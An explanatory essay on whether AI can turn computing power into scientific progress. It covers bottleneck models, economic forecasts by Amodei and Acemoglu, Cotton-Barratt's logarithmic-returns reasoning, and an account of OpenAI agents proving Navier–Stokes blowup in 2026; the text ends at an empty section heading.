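# Can AI turn computing power into scientific discovery, and what would limit it

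## What it means to turn computing power into research progress

AI systems now do parts of scientific research that only people could do a few years ago, such as proving theorems, writing and running programs, suggesting hypotheses and choosing experiments. The amount of this work a laboratory or company gets done increasingly depends on how much computing power it will pay for, and computing power is much easier to buy in bulk than the time of trained scientists. But science may not speed up to match. Promising cancer drugs, for example, must be tested before they can cure anyone, and the tests have to wait for cells and patients to respond.

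Computing power is usually shortened to "compute." People measure it in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time, tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) or dollars. Researchers use it in three main ways.

One way to turn computing power into research progress is to train a specialised predictor, by collecting a large set of measurements and adjusting a neural network until its outputs match them. The standard example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind trained to predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Training takes most of the computing power, and each prediction afterward takes little. But researchers can build such a predictor only where someone has already gathered the data.

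They can also run a general-purpose model for longer. A reasoning model is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, and taking more steps often lets it solve harder problems. An agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps by itself. An agent asked to speed up a program edits the code, runs it, reads the timings and edits again. A user can leave one agent running for a week or run thousands at once. All of this uses inference compute, which is the compute for running a trained model rather than training it. The user chooses how much to use, usually without knowing how much the problem will need, so the choice calls for a probability model of the problem's difficulty.

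Simulating nature is a much older use of computing power. A program solves the equations for the air around a wing or the electrons in a crystal, and the engineer gets an estimate without building the wing. The simulation replaces a measurement to the extent that the equations are right and the computer can solve them accurately enough. The three uses can be combined, as when an agent uses a predictor to narrow down its candidates and then a simulation to rank the ones that remain.

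### Proposing, testing, revising

However researchers spend computing power, the work follows a loop. A person or a program proposes a candidate, such as a proof, a molecule or a design. A test shows whether it works, and the result guides the next proposal. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, describe research as a search through enormous numbers of possible combinations and divide it into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, working out a design, and testing. The first three stages are all forms of proposing.

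A verifier is any procedure that shows whether a proposed answer is right, or how good it is. Examples include Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof, and a test that times how fast a piece of software runs. An open-ended problem, such as finding out what causes Alzheimer's disease, has no agreed score that shows whether work on it is getting closer to a valuable result. Validation means testing whether a proposed result is true, by proof, calculation, experiment or trial. Agrawal and colleagues mention an AI screen of chemical compounds that found a possible antibiotic against the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii*. Validating that result starts with testing the compound on the bacteria in a dish.

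The value of making proposals cheaper depends on how much it costs to test them. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is right, each costs $10 to produce, and the test never errs. If a test costs one cent, as a short run of a program might, finding a correct proposal costs about $10,000 on average, nearly all of it spent on producing proposals. Making proposals ten times cheaper cuts that to about $1,000. If the test is instead a laboratory experiment that costs $10,000, finding a correct proposal costs about $10 million on average, and making proposals ten times cheaper saves less than 0.1% of that.

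If one proposal in a hundred is right instead of one in a thousand, the cost of a success falls tenfold, whether tests are cheap or expensive. When tests are cheap, compute can produce progress through the number of guesses alone, but when they are expensive it has to produce better guesses, which is harder to achieve by spending more.

Real tests also make mistakes, and the mistakes matter more when there are many proposals to test. Suppose a test wrongly passes one bad candidate in a hundred. If it is used on the same thousand candidates, only one of which is right, it will pass about ten wrong answers along with the right one. Someone then has to sort them out by a slower method.

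Experiments also take time. A laboratory can test a hundred molecules at once, but if the second round of tests depends on the results of the first, it can't start until the first is finished. More compute doesn't shorten that wait unless it makes one of the rounds unnecessary.

### Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is a research step whose slowness limits the speed of the whole project, however fast the other steps become. A cell culture that takes two weeks to grow is a bottleneck if every new idea has to wait for it. The standard way to reason about bottlenecks comes from a point Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about computers with several processors. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part originally took.

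Take a project that lasts two years, one of them spent on thinking (reading, planning, analysing, writing) and one on experiments. If thinking becomes instantaneous, the project still takes a year, so it goes only twice as fast. Thinking that is merely ten times faster already gives most of this, since the project then takes 1.1 years and the speed-up is about 1.8. In general, if thinking takes a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, then

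speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The overall speedup stays below 1/(1 − *p*) however large *s* becomes. A field where thinking takes nine tenths of the time (*p* = 0.9) could progress up to ten times faster.

Such estimates vary widely between fields. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), the economist Alex Imas and co-authors estimate that if AI took on the nonphysical work of science, output would double in some fields and rise 15-fold in computer science and statistics. If Amdahl's law alone determined these multiples, physical work would take half of the time in the slow fields and about 7% in the fast ones.

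It probably isn't the whole calculation. The law takes the amount of experimental work as given, whereas a better idea can make some of the experiments unnecessary, as in the example where one proposal in a hundred was right instead of one in a thousand. Agrawal and colleagues write the productivity of science as a product of four numbers, one for each of their stages:

ω = α × β × γ × δ.

If research output is the product of how well each stage performs, a tenfold gain in any one stage gives a tenfold gain overall, with no ceiling, although a stage that barely functions still keeps total output low. This model suits an AI that makes each experiment more productive, while Amdahl's sum, which adds up the time each stage takes, suits one that only plans the same experiments sooner. Real fields will fall somewhere between the two, and economists have a formal model of research tasks with a parameter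 for how much the slow tasks hold back the rest.

### Amodei's forecast and Acemoglu's doubts

The best-known optimistic forecast comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, counted from the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI". By that he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. It would run as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

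Amodei did not expect such a system to transform everything at once. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposed asking the same question about intelligence, and he named five things that could similarly limit the gains from adding more of it.

- The speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another.
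- The need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, and a far better mind would manage only a little further.
- Constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials or people's reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws, which nothing gets around.

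He thought that intelligence would gradually make it possible to get around all of these limits except the last, for instance through new cell experiments that replace animal experiments.

Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up starts from his claim that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggested to him that skill matters more than long searching. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. And since most such discoveries don't depend on each other, many teams could pursue them at once. Amodei was very sceptical of a century's progress in one year, because experiments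 and equipment design need a certain number of rounds, but he was open to a thousand years' worth in 5 to 10. He thought these delays would limit progress much more than the number of projects that could run in parallel.

This argument is based on discoveries that succeeded. CRISPR shows that an idea can go unnoticed for decades, but we can't tell from successes how many other problems stayed unsolved because no one could make the necessary measurements. Repeated success by the same few people may reflect their laboratories and funding as much as their skill. The tenfold figure is a guess, as he said himself.

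Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a 2024 Nobel laureate, usually represents the opposite view. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He estimated that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the US economy, that using it would be profitable in 23% of those, and that costs there would fall by 14.4% on average. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of 0.66%, which he treated as an upper limit. He then lowered it to 0.53% because many of the remaining tasks lack a verifier, meaning an objective measure of success that a machine can learn from.

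Acemoglu's calculation has no term for faster science. He acknowledged that AI could have revolutionary effects by changing how research works, citing protein folding and new crystal structures as examples, but he left such effects out because large advances of that sort seemed unlikely within ten years. He gave little further argument for this. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that if many of the gains arrived in years 10 to 15, the paper would be misleading even if its wording was defensible. Even without science, the estimate depends heavily on its inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares it with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who got 6.8% from the same formula with more generous inputs.

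Neither man has changed his view much since. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, though it might also take considerably longer. In February 2026 he spoke of economic growth of around 10 to 15% a year. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that such growth is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and they find 4 to 5% more plausible. They believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but expect the economy to respond with long lags.

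Acemoglu has changed his view of what AI can do more than his forecast of its economic effects. In June 2026 he still put the ten-year productivity gain at about 0.55%, and he said in an interview for Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (2026) that very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities across all kinds of tasks. A month later, on Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he said he would now raise his numbers a little, "but not radically", because the models had improved faster than he expected but the applications built on them had developed slowly. In August, in Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026), he credited AI with real advances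 in science and mathematics and praised the way it was producing proofs. Those advances should matter for his forecast, because an article from MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, reports that he named a greater ability to make new discoveries, such as materials or drugs, as one of the few things that would change his estimates considerably.

Amodei forecasts discoveries and treatments, counted from the day powerful AI arrives, while Acemoglu forecasts the productivity of a whole economy between 2024 and 2034, so both could turn out roughly right. If powerful AI arrived in 2027 and biology then sped up tenfold, much of the economic benefit could still come after 2034. They do disagree about how soon AI can change the process of research, and evidence from particular fields can help answer that question.

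The seven cases below are ordered roughly by how hard their answers are to check, starting with the easiest. Mathematics comes first, because a computer can check a finished proof. Programs come next, some with an automatic score and some without, followed by biological hypotheses, new materials, models of proteins and cells, and experiments in an automated laboratory. Drugs come last, because the only way to check one is to give it to patients and wait.

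## How to value effort on a problem of unknown difficulty

When someone is deciding whether to put another $1 million into an unsolved research problem, usually nobody can say how much the problem needs in total. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the University of Oxford proposed a simple way to reason about such cases in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), written for a research group called the Global Priorities Project. He had ordinary research budgets in mind, but the method suits inference compute especially well, because compute comes in fairly uniform units and a user can always buy more.

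In the model, each problem has a difficulty, D. Effort achieves nothing until it reaches D, at which point the problem is completely solved. Nobody knows D beforehand, even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test of this uncertainty, Cotton-Barratt suggested that no tenfold range should have more than about a 30% chance of containing D. The model is meant for one-off problems, such as proving a theorem, rather than tasks like proofreading a book, where the first few pages show how long the rest will take.

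### A flat belief on a logarithmic scale

Let *x* be the smallest amount of money that could plausibly solve the problem and *y* the largest. Cotton-Barratt assumes that D is equally likely to fall anywhere between them on a logarithmic scale, so the range from $10,000 to $100,000 is as likely to contain it as the range from $1 billion to $10 billion. This is a log-uniform distribution. On a graph with a logarithmic axis it looks like a box, and spending *z* covers the part of the box between *x* and *z*. The chance of success is the share of the box's width covered so far:

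chance of success by *z* = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

Each doubling of *z* adds log 2 to the top of this fraction, so every doubling raises the chance of success by the same amount. Each doubling also costs twice as much as the last, so the extra chance bought by one more dollar falls in proportion to 1/*z*. A realistic belief about the difficulty would look more like a smooth hump than a box, but in the example Cotton-Barratt drew, the two differed by little more than a factor of two over the middle of the range.

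Suppose a mathematical problem could take anything from $10,000 to $10 billion of compute to solve, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold steps in that range. Each tenfold increase in spending then adds 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, to the chance of success, so spending $1 million gives a chance of one in three. If that fails, the problem must need more than $1 million, and only four steps remain. Raising spending to $10 million then has a 25% chance of solving it.

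So far this takes for granted that the problem can be solved at all. Suppose the chance of that was only 50% to begin with. A solvable problem would withstand $1 million of effort two times in three, and an unsolvable one always would. After the failure, the chance that the problem is solvable is therefore

(0.5 × 2/3) / (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5) = 40%,

and the next tenfold increase is worth 40% of 25%, or 10%.

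The box needs an upper limit, which may be hard to name. Someone with no idea of a problem's scale should hold a belief about its difficulty that looks the same at every scale, which makes it a power law. Once *z* has gone into the problem without success, the belief becomes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the problem needs more than some larger amount *w* is (*z*/*w*)^α. The next unit of resources then has a chance of α/*z* of solving the problem. α has to come from experience with other problems, and a larger α means a solution is probably closer.

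In the box model, the corresponding chance is 1/(*z* × ln(*y*/*z*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Both formulas contain the factor 1/*z* and differ mainly near the top of the box. The table gives the chance that the next tenfold increase in total spending will solve the example problem, with α set to 1/8 so that the models agree at $1 million.

| Spent so far without success | Box, certainly solvable | Box, 50% solvable at the start | Pareto, α = 1/8 |
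|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 17% | 8% | 25% |
| $1 million | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| $100 million | 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| $1 billion | 100% | 14% | 25% |

The 100% comes entirely from the box's hard edge. Nobody who had spent $1 billion without solving the problem would be sure of solving it by $10 billion. Allowing for the possibility that the problem is unsolvable mostly fixes this, and the third column is probably the most sensible for open research problems.

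### When reasoning gets ten times cheaper

If the price of reasoning falls tenfold, the problem still needs as many operations as before, but each dollar buys ten times as many. Measured in dollars, the box now runs from $1,000 to $1 billion. A budget of $1 million gives a 50% chance of success instead of 33%. The gain is the same, about 17 percentage points, for any budget between $10,000 and $1 billion.

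The effect is larger for problems that past work failed to solve. If a problem is certainly solvable but $1 million of work at the old price has failed to solve it, another $1 million would have a 7.5% chance of solving it at the old price and a 26% chance at the new price.

In the Pareto model, a fall in the price of effort can make abandoned problems worth reopening. Suppose a solution is worth $100 million and α is 1/8. The next dollar is worth spending as long as α/*z* × $100 million is more than $1, which means stopping at $12.5 million. If the price then falls tenfold, the same past effort would have cost only $1.25 million, so it makes sense to spend up to another $11.25 million, with a 25% chance of success. Every problem abandoned because the next dollar wasn't worth spending becomes worth reopening at the same time. A sudden fall in price should therefore bring a burst of solutions,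 which thins out unless the price falls again.

The factor 1/*z* also favours spreading a budget widely. Imagine $10 million and a large supply of equally valuable, certainly solvable problems like the one in the example:

- $10 million on one problem solves half a problem on average.
- $1 million on each of ten solves about three.
- $100,000 on each of a hundred solves about seventeen.
- $10,000 on each of a thousand solves none, because $10,000 is the least that could work.

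So it is worth trying many problems briefly, provided that each attempt is long enough to have a chance of success. Concentrating effort makes sense once some attempts show signs of progress or fresh problems run out, or when one problem matters much more than the others. Under the Pareto formula, an extra dollar is equally useful on every problem if spending on each is proportional to its value. Cotton-Barratt also conjectured this rule for cases where people know the values but not the difficulties. OpenAI reallocated effort on a large scale when it shifted agents between problems during its Navier–Stokes search. On a much smaller scale, a 2025 method described by MIT News adjusts how many candidate solutions a language model explores for a single question according to how promising they look partway through.

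When someone tries many problems, the cost of each solution should include the money spent on failures. Willison (2026) reported in an August blog post that OpenAI had solved ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science for under $2,000 of tokens each, but had not said how many other problems it spent that much on and failed to solve. At $2,000 per problem, the average cost of a solution would be $4,000 if OpenAI tried 20 problems and $400,000 if it tried 2,000.

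Putting a value on success takes one more step, because somebody will probably solve a solvable problem eventually. Extra effort mostly makes the solution arrive sooner. If the world spends *R* dollars a year on a problem, one more dollar brings the solution forward by about 1/*R* of a year. From this, Cotton-Barratt derived a rule of thumb:

value of an extra dollar ≈ *p* × *B* / (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*)),

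where *B* is the yearly benefit of having the solution and *p* is the chance of finding it by the time total spending reaches *y*. For fusion power he guessed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world had spent a hundred times as much as it had so far. The result is about $22 of benefit per dollar. If reaching that 50% took ten thousand times past spending instead of a hundred, the logarithm would double and the answer would fall only to $11. An equally large mistake about the benefit would change the answer a hundredfold.

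### From one problem to a whole field

Because a field contains many problems, the logarithm can describe what researchers actually achieve in it as well as what they should expect to achieve. Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed in *The law of logarithmic returns* that progress in a field grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it.

To see why, suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally useful to solve. Solving the first group costs $10 million, the second $100 million and the third $1 billion. Each group costs ten times as much as the one before but still yields only ten solutions. The argument holds only if difficulty is spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and no single discovery outweighs all the rest.

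Returns to effort can be roughly logarithmic even when researchers don't know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt simulated 200 problems, each 5% harder than the last, with equal effort going into all of them at once. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of total effort, the return on an extra unit fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of 2 that a logarithm gives. With only 100 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.4, because effort became concentrated on the few left unsolved.

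If the law holds and resources grow by a constant percentage each year, progress comes at a constant rate. Cotton-Barratt found several examples that seemed to fit:

- The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources for science grew exponentially.
- The number of new drugs approved in the United States had grown about linearly despite exponentially rising spending.
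- In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage, which the law predicts if firms learn by producing and their improvements multiply.

Drug approvals are weak evidence, since Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that other causes might be holding them back. He also cited work by Roland Wagner-Döbler on how the number of first-rate contributors to a field grew with the total number of contributors. Growth was logarithmic in mature fields but considerably faster in young ones, where it followed the square root of the total.

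Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, analysing 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020. Their index of knowledge grew linearly while the number of papers grew exponentially. But they built the index from the entropy of the citation network, and the entropy of a network of *N* papers can't exceed log *N*. When *N* grows exponentially, such an index can hardly grow faster than linearly in the long run, whatever the papers contain. Their separate check of 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 is more informative. It found no significant trend in the time from conjecture to proof.

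The law implies that a tenfold increase in a field's resources should produce as much progress as 78 years of growth at 3% a year. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of medical research that grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade, so a tenfold increase would add almost four years. That requires ten times as much of everything, including laboratories and patients. If only reasoning becomes more plentiful, the gain will be smaller, but we can't calculate how much smaller from the law alone.

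### Where the logarithm fails

The model works badly when people know something about a problem's structure. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that an extra $100 will not produce fusion power today, because a solution clearly isn't that close. A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 essay that builds on his work, gives the example of a COVID vaccine. Going from $1 million to $2 million could not have solved the problem, because $2 million doesn't pay for distributing doses to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. Cotton-Barratt handles such cases by multiplying the chance of success by a correction factor, which is close to zero when a solution is plainly out of reach. But the model provides no way to estimate that factor.

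We may also know an upper limit on the difficulty. If a computer could settle a question by checking every case for $100 million, D can't be higher than that. The belief about D then has a spike at $100 million, so the last stretch of spending up to that amount is worth far more than an ordinary doubling.

Little evidence supports the Pareto version. When a reader of the Global Priorities Project essay asked whether any set of solved problems had followed a Pareto distribution, Cotton-Barratt referred to a theoretical argument and offered no data. The closest historical test is *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012), which used 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, 60 of them settled. A constant 1% chance of resolution per year fitted about as well as any alternative. Distributions with power-law tails fitted slightly worse, but the data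 were too limited to rule them out.

Even a perfect fit to a constant yearly chance wouldn't refute the Pareto model, because the model gives a chance per unit of effort and Hisano and Sornette measured years. If the total effort *z* spent on a conjecture grows by 2% a year, about as fast as they assumed the number of mathematicians was growing, then a chance of α/*z* per unit of effort becomes a constant chance of α × 2% per year, which equals their 1% when α is 1/2.

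Language models provide cleaner data, since each attempt at a problem takes roughly the same amount of computing. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts by a family of models at 128 problems from a standard mathematics benchmark. On each problem, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across all the problems shrank more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a few problems with tiny chances of success made up more and more of the failures. This is the Pareto pattern, and it arises here without a fixed threshold D, which suggests that Cotton-Barratt's simplification does little harm. But these were benchmark problems with known answers, so we can't use the result to determine the right α for open research, or whether one exists.

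Reasoning may also bring better than logarithmic returns, at least in the quality of ideas. Suppose a model generates many independent proposals and a verifier picks the best. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of a million only about 4.9, so returns are even worse than logarithmic. If quality has a heavy tail, with a few proposals far better than the rest, the best one can improve in proportion to a power of the number tried. With a Pareto tail of shape 2, every tenfold increase in proposals makes the best about three times as good.

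This works only if the verifier can recognise the rare excellent proposal. Reasoning in sequence might also give better than logarithmic returns, because later steps can build on earlier ones and good judgement can discard most of the branches. But returns are logarithmic again if the number of possible branches still multiplies at each step while each step adds a similar gain.

A method invented for one theorem may also make twenty others easier to prove, but the law of logarithmic returns treats each problem's difficulty as fixed in advance. We might expect Wagner-Döbler's square-root growth in young fields if early discoveries make later ones possible, though the number of contributors is a poor measure of the number of discoveries.

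### A bad approach or a hard problem

Cotton-Barratt's *z* is the total effort on a problem, however people divide it among approaches. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models that division. A solver can pay a fixed cost at any time to think of a new approach, which may be valid or flawed. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver can't observe whether an approach is valid or the problem is easy, so a lack of success may mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard.

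If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to work on each approach for a fixed time, then drop it for a new one and never go back. Wu proved that when the difficulty is unknown, it is best to return to abandoned approaches.

In one of his examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes, on average, half a unit of time if the problem is easy and one unit if it is hard. The solver should work on the first approach until time 1.06, then on a second until 2.12. The solver should then split effort between the two until 2.25 before starting a third.

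Bayes' rule explains why the solver returns to the first approach. When the solver leaves it, the chance that it is valid has fallen from 75% to about 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to 60%. After the second approach fails for just as long, the chance that the problem is hard is about 69%. The problem's difficulty is now a more likely explanation for the first failure, so the chance that the first approach is valid rises to about 43%, although nobody has worked on it in the meantime. A new approach would probably be slow to succeed too, so the solver gives the old ones more time before starting another.

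In each successive round of this kind, the solver puts more total effort into every approach before adding another. If even a hard problem can be solved, the solver never stops adding approaches. Long failure on all the existing ones eventually suggests that they are all flawed, in which case their failure is not evidence of how hard the problem is. If a hard problem is impossible, the solver stops after a finite number of approaches.

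Wu assumes that all new approaches look equally promising, which is rarely true in research. He argues that when they differ, the solver should try the most promising first, and that returning to old ones can then make sense even when the difficulty is known, because the remaining new ones get worse. In the version with known difficulty, the solver should also spend less time on each approach when new ones are easier to find. If language models make ideas easy to generate while testing them still takes a lot of effort, researchers should move on sooner but keep records good enough to let them come back.

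## Mathematics: OpenAI's search for a Navier–Stokes solution

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Mathematicians had not known whether this was possible, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in less than four days. Nobody could have predicted how much compute it would take, or whether any amount would be enough.

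### What the agents proved

The equations apply Newton's second law to every point of a fluid. For a fluid that keeps a constant density, the main one is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* − ν∇²*u* = *f*.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point. The first two terms are the fluid's acceleration, ∇*p* is the effect of pressure differences, ν∇²*u* is the effect of viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, and *f* is an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The open question was whether a motion that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup or singularity. Viscosity tends to smooth motion out, and the mathematician Diego Córdoba recalled in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years ago nobody believed Navier–Stokes had a singularity.

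The official problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one would settle it. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always keeps flowing smoothly, in infinite space or in a box that repeats periodically. Under statements C and D, some smooth force and smooth starting motion lead to a breakdown in the same two settings. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force stirs it into a vortex. The vortex spirals inward, growing thinner, longer and faster until its speed exceeds every limit, though its total energy stays finite.

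The agents could choose the force freely, but it had to be smooth. Anyone can write down a motion that blows up, insert it into the left side of the equation and calculate the force that would produce it. But that force will normally become infinite too, so it isn't smooth. The agents had to find a motion whose terms become enormous but cancel so exactly that only a smooth force remains.

The result has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast. It also left some experts unsatisfied. Most of them state the problem without an outside force, so some might see the solution as a loophole, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Statement C doesn't contradict statement A, so after September it was still possible that a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly.

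### Five days in September

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. The company had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they launched agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups whose members sent each other messages. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of each problem, so for Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove statements A and B while others tried C and D.

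OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on this problem for about 50 hours and found a smooth flow that blows up with no outside force.

This surprised the researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof to read. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with the others. One group, with about 10,000 agents running at once, reached a proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model then took 17 hours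 to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

People therefore still decided how to allocate the compute. They tried many problems, using a modest amount of compute on each, and concentrated on one when a related problem was solved. This is roughly the strategy implied by the logarithmic model when nobody knows how hard each problem is.

### What it cost

The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion in solving Navier–Stokes. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which works out to $50 per million tokens. The table applies that price to the parts of the run.

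| | Agents | Hours | Agent-hours | Output tokens | Cost at $50 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | nearly 100 | about 50 | about 5,000 | not published | unknown |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | up to 88 | up to 880,000 | 130 billion | $6.5 million |
| All problems | not published | not published | not published | 300 billion | $15 million |

OpenAI's statements are consistent with these figures. Its executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research, told Quanta Magazine that it cost several million. The company also said at a news conference that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. The $15 million figure probably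 comes from the same multiplication as Willison's. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) cites an estimate of at least $10 million for computing and electricity, but gives no calculation.

These estimates are all rough. The internal model was more capable than Astra and may cost more to run, but a public price normally includes a profit that OpenAI doesn't pay itself. Willison's calculation also leaves out the tokens the agents read and the cost of training the model.

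The 880,000 agent-hours are an upper bound for the group that found the proof, because the 88 hours began when the first agents started and many others joined later. If the Euler run started at the same time as the rest and all 10,000 agents moved to Navier–Stokes when it ended, they worked on it for 38 hours, or 380,000 agent-hours. By these two estimates, Navier–Stokes took 75 to 175 times as much work as Euler, or about two orders of magnitude more. The comparison is imperfect because the Navier–Stokes agents had a better model for part of the time and could read the Euler proof.

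If the Euler agents wrote tokens at the same rate as the others, their proof cost roughly $40,000 to $90,000 at Astra's price. The Euler result may be the more striking of the two because it needed no outside force and cost about as much as a junior researcher's annual salary.

The other problems took 170 billion tokens, worth about $8.5 million, and on this estimate the Euler run used only about 1% of those tokens. Most of the rest presumably went to problems that the agents failed to solve. But OpenAI hasn't published a full list of the problems or how much it spent on each, so we can't tell whether agents made a serious attempt at the remaining Millennium problems or only a brief one before moving to Navier–Stokes. Failure after $3 million would be much stronger evidence that a problem is hard than failure after $30,000.

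### The method the agents started from

Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the approach that led to the Navier–Stokes proof. They built their solutions by hand, in infinitely many layers, while most others in the field simulated a possible blowup on a computer and then proved that the numerical errors didn't matter.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the idea by writing the whole left side of the equation as *N*(*u*). Suppose we already have a gentle flow *u*₁ that needs a smooth force *f*₁:

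*N*(*u*₁) = *f*₁.

Now add a small, rapidly varying correction *u*₂, which changes the force by *f*₂:

*N*(*u*₁ + *u*₂) = *f*₁ + *f*₂.

The aim is to make *u*₂ fairly large while keeping *f*₂ tiny. The same step can then be repeated forever, adding a still finer correction each time. If all goes well, the velocities add up to a blowup while the forces add up to something smooth. Each layer can grow without much extra force because the flow beneath it amplifies the finer ripples until they dominate.

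By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used such layers to make a version of the Euler equations blow up, but the total force was too rough for the Millennium problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then tried to make the force smooth, with a lot of help from language models. After most of a year of slow progress, they succeeded for the Euler equations on August 15, 2026.

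OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* (2026) also adds ever finer ripples to a flow, and it cites Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for a similar use of layers. A ripple can barely change the velocity and still affect how sharply the velocity changes from point to point. In one dimension, for example, the wave sin(*kx*)/*k* gets lower as *k* grows, but its steepest slope is always 1. In OpenAI's proof, each ripple starts out extremely small, and the existing flow stretches it until it's strong enough to amplify the next one. Each ripple starts so much smaller than the one before that the sum of the starting ripples is smooth, but the steepness of the velocity at the centre still grows without limit in a finite time.

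The agents could read the published literature, so the 88 hours don't measure the effort needed to solve the problem from scratch. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that Alpöge and Buckmaster's method was highly likely to extend to Navier–Stokes, so the compute may have brought the solution forward by only weeks or months. It's harder to say how soon someone would otherwise have solved the Euler equations without a force.

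### The rumour and the dispute over credit

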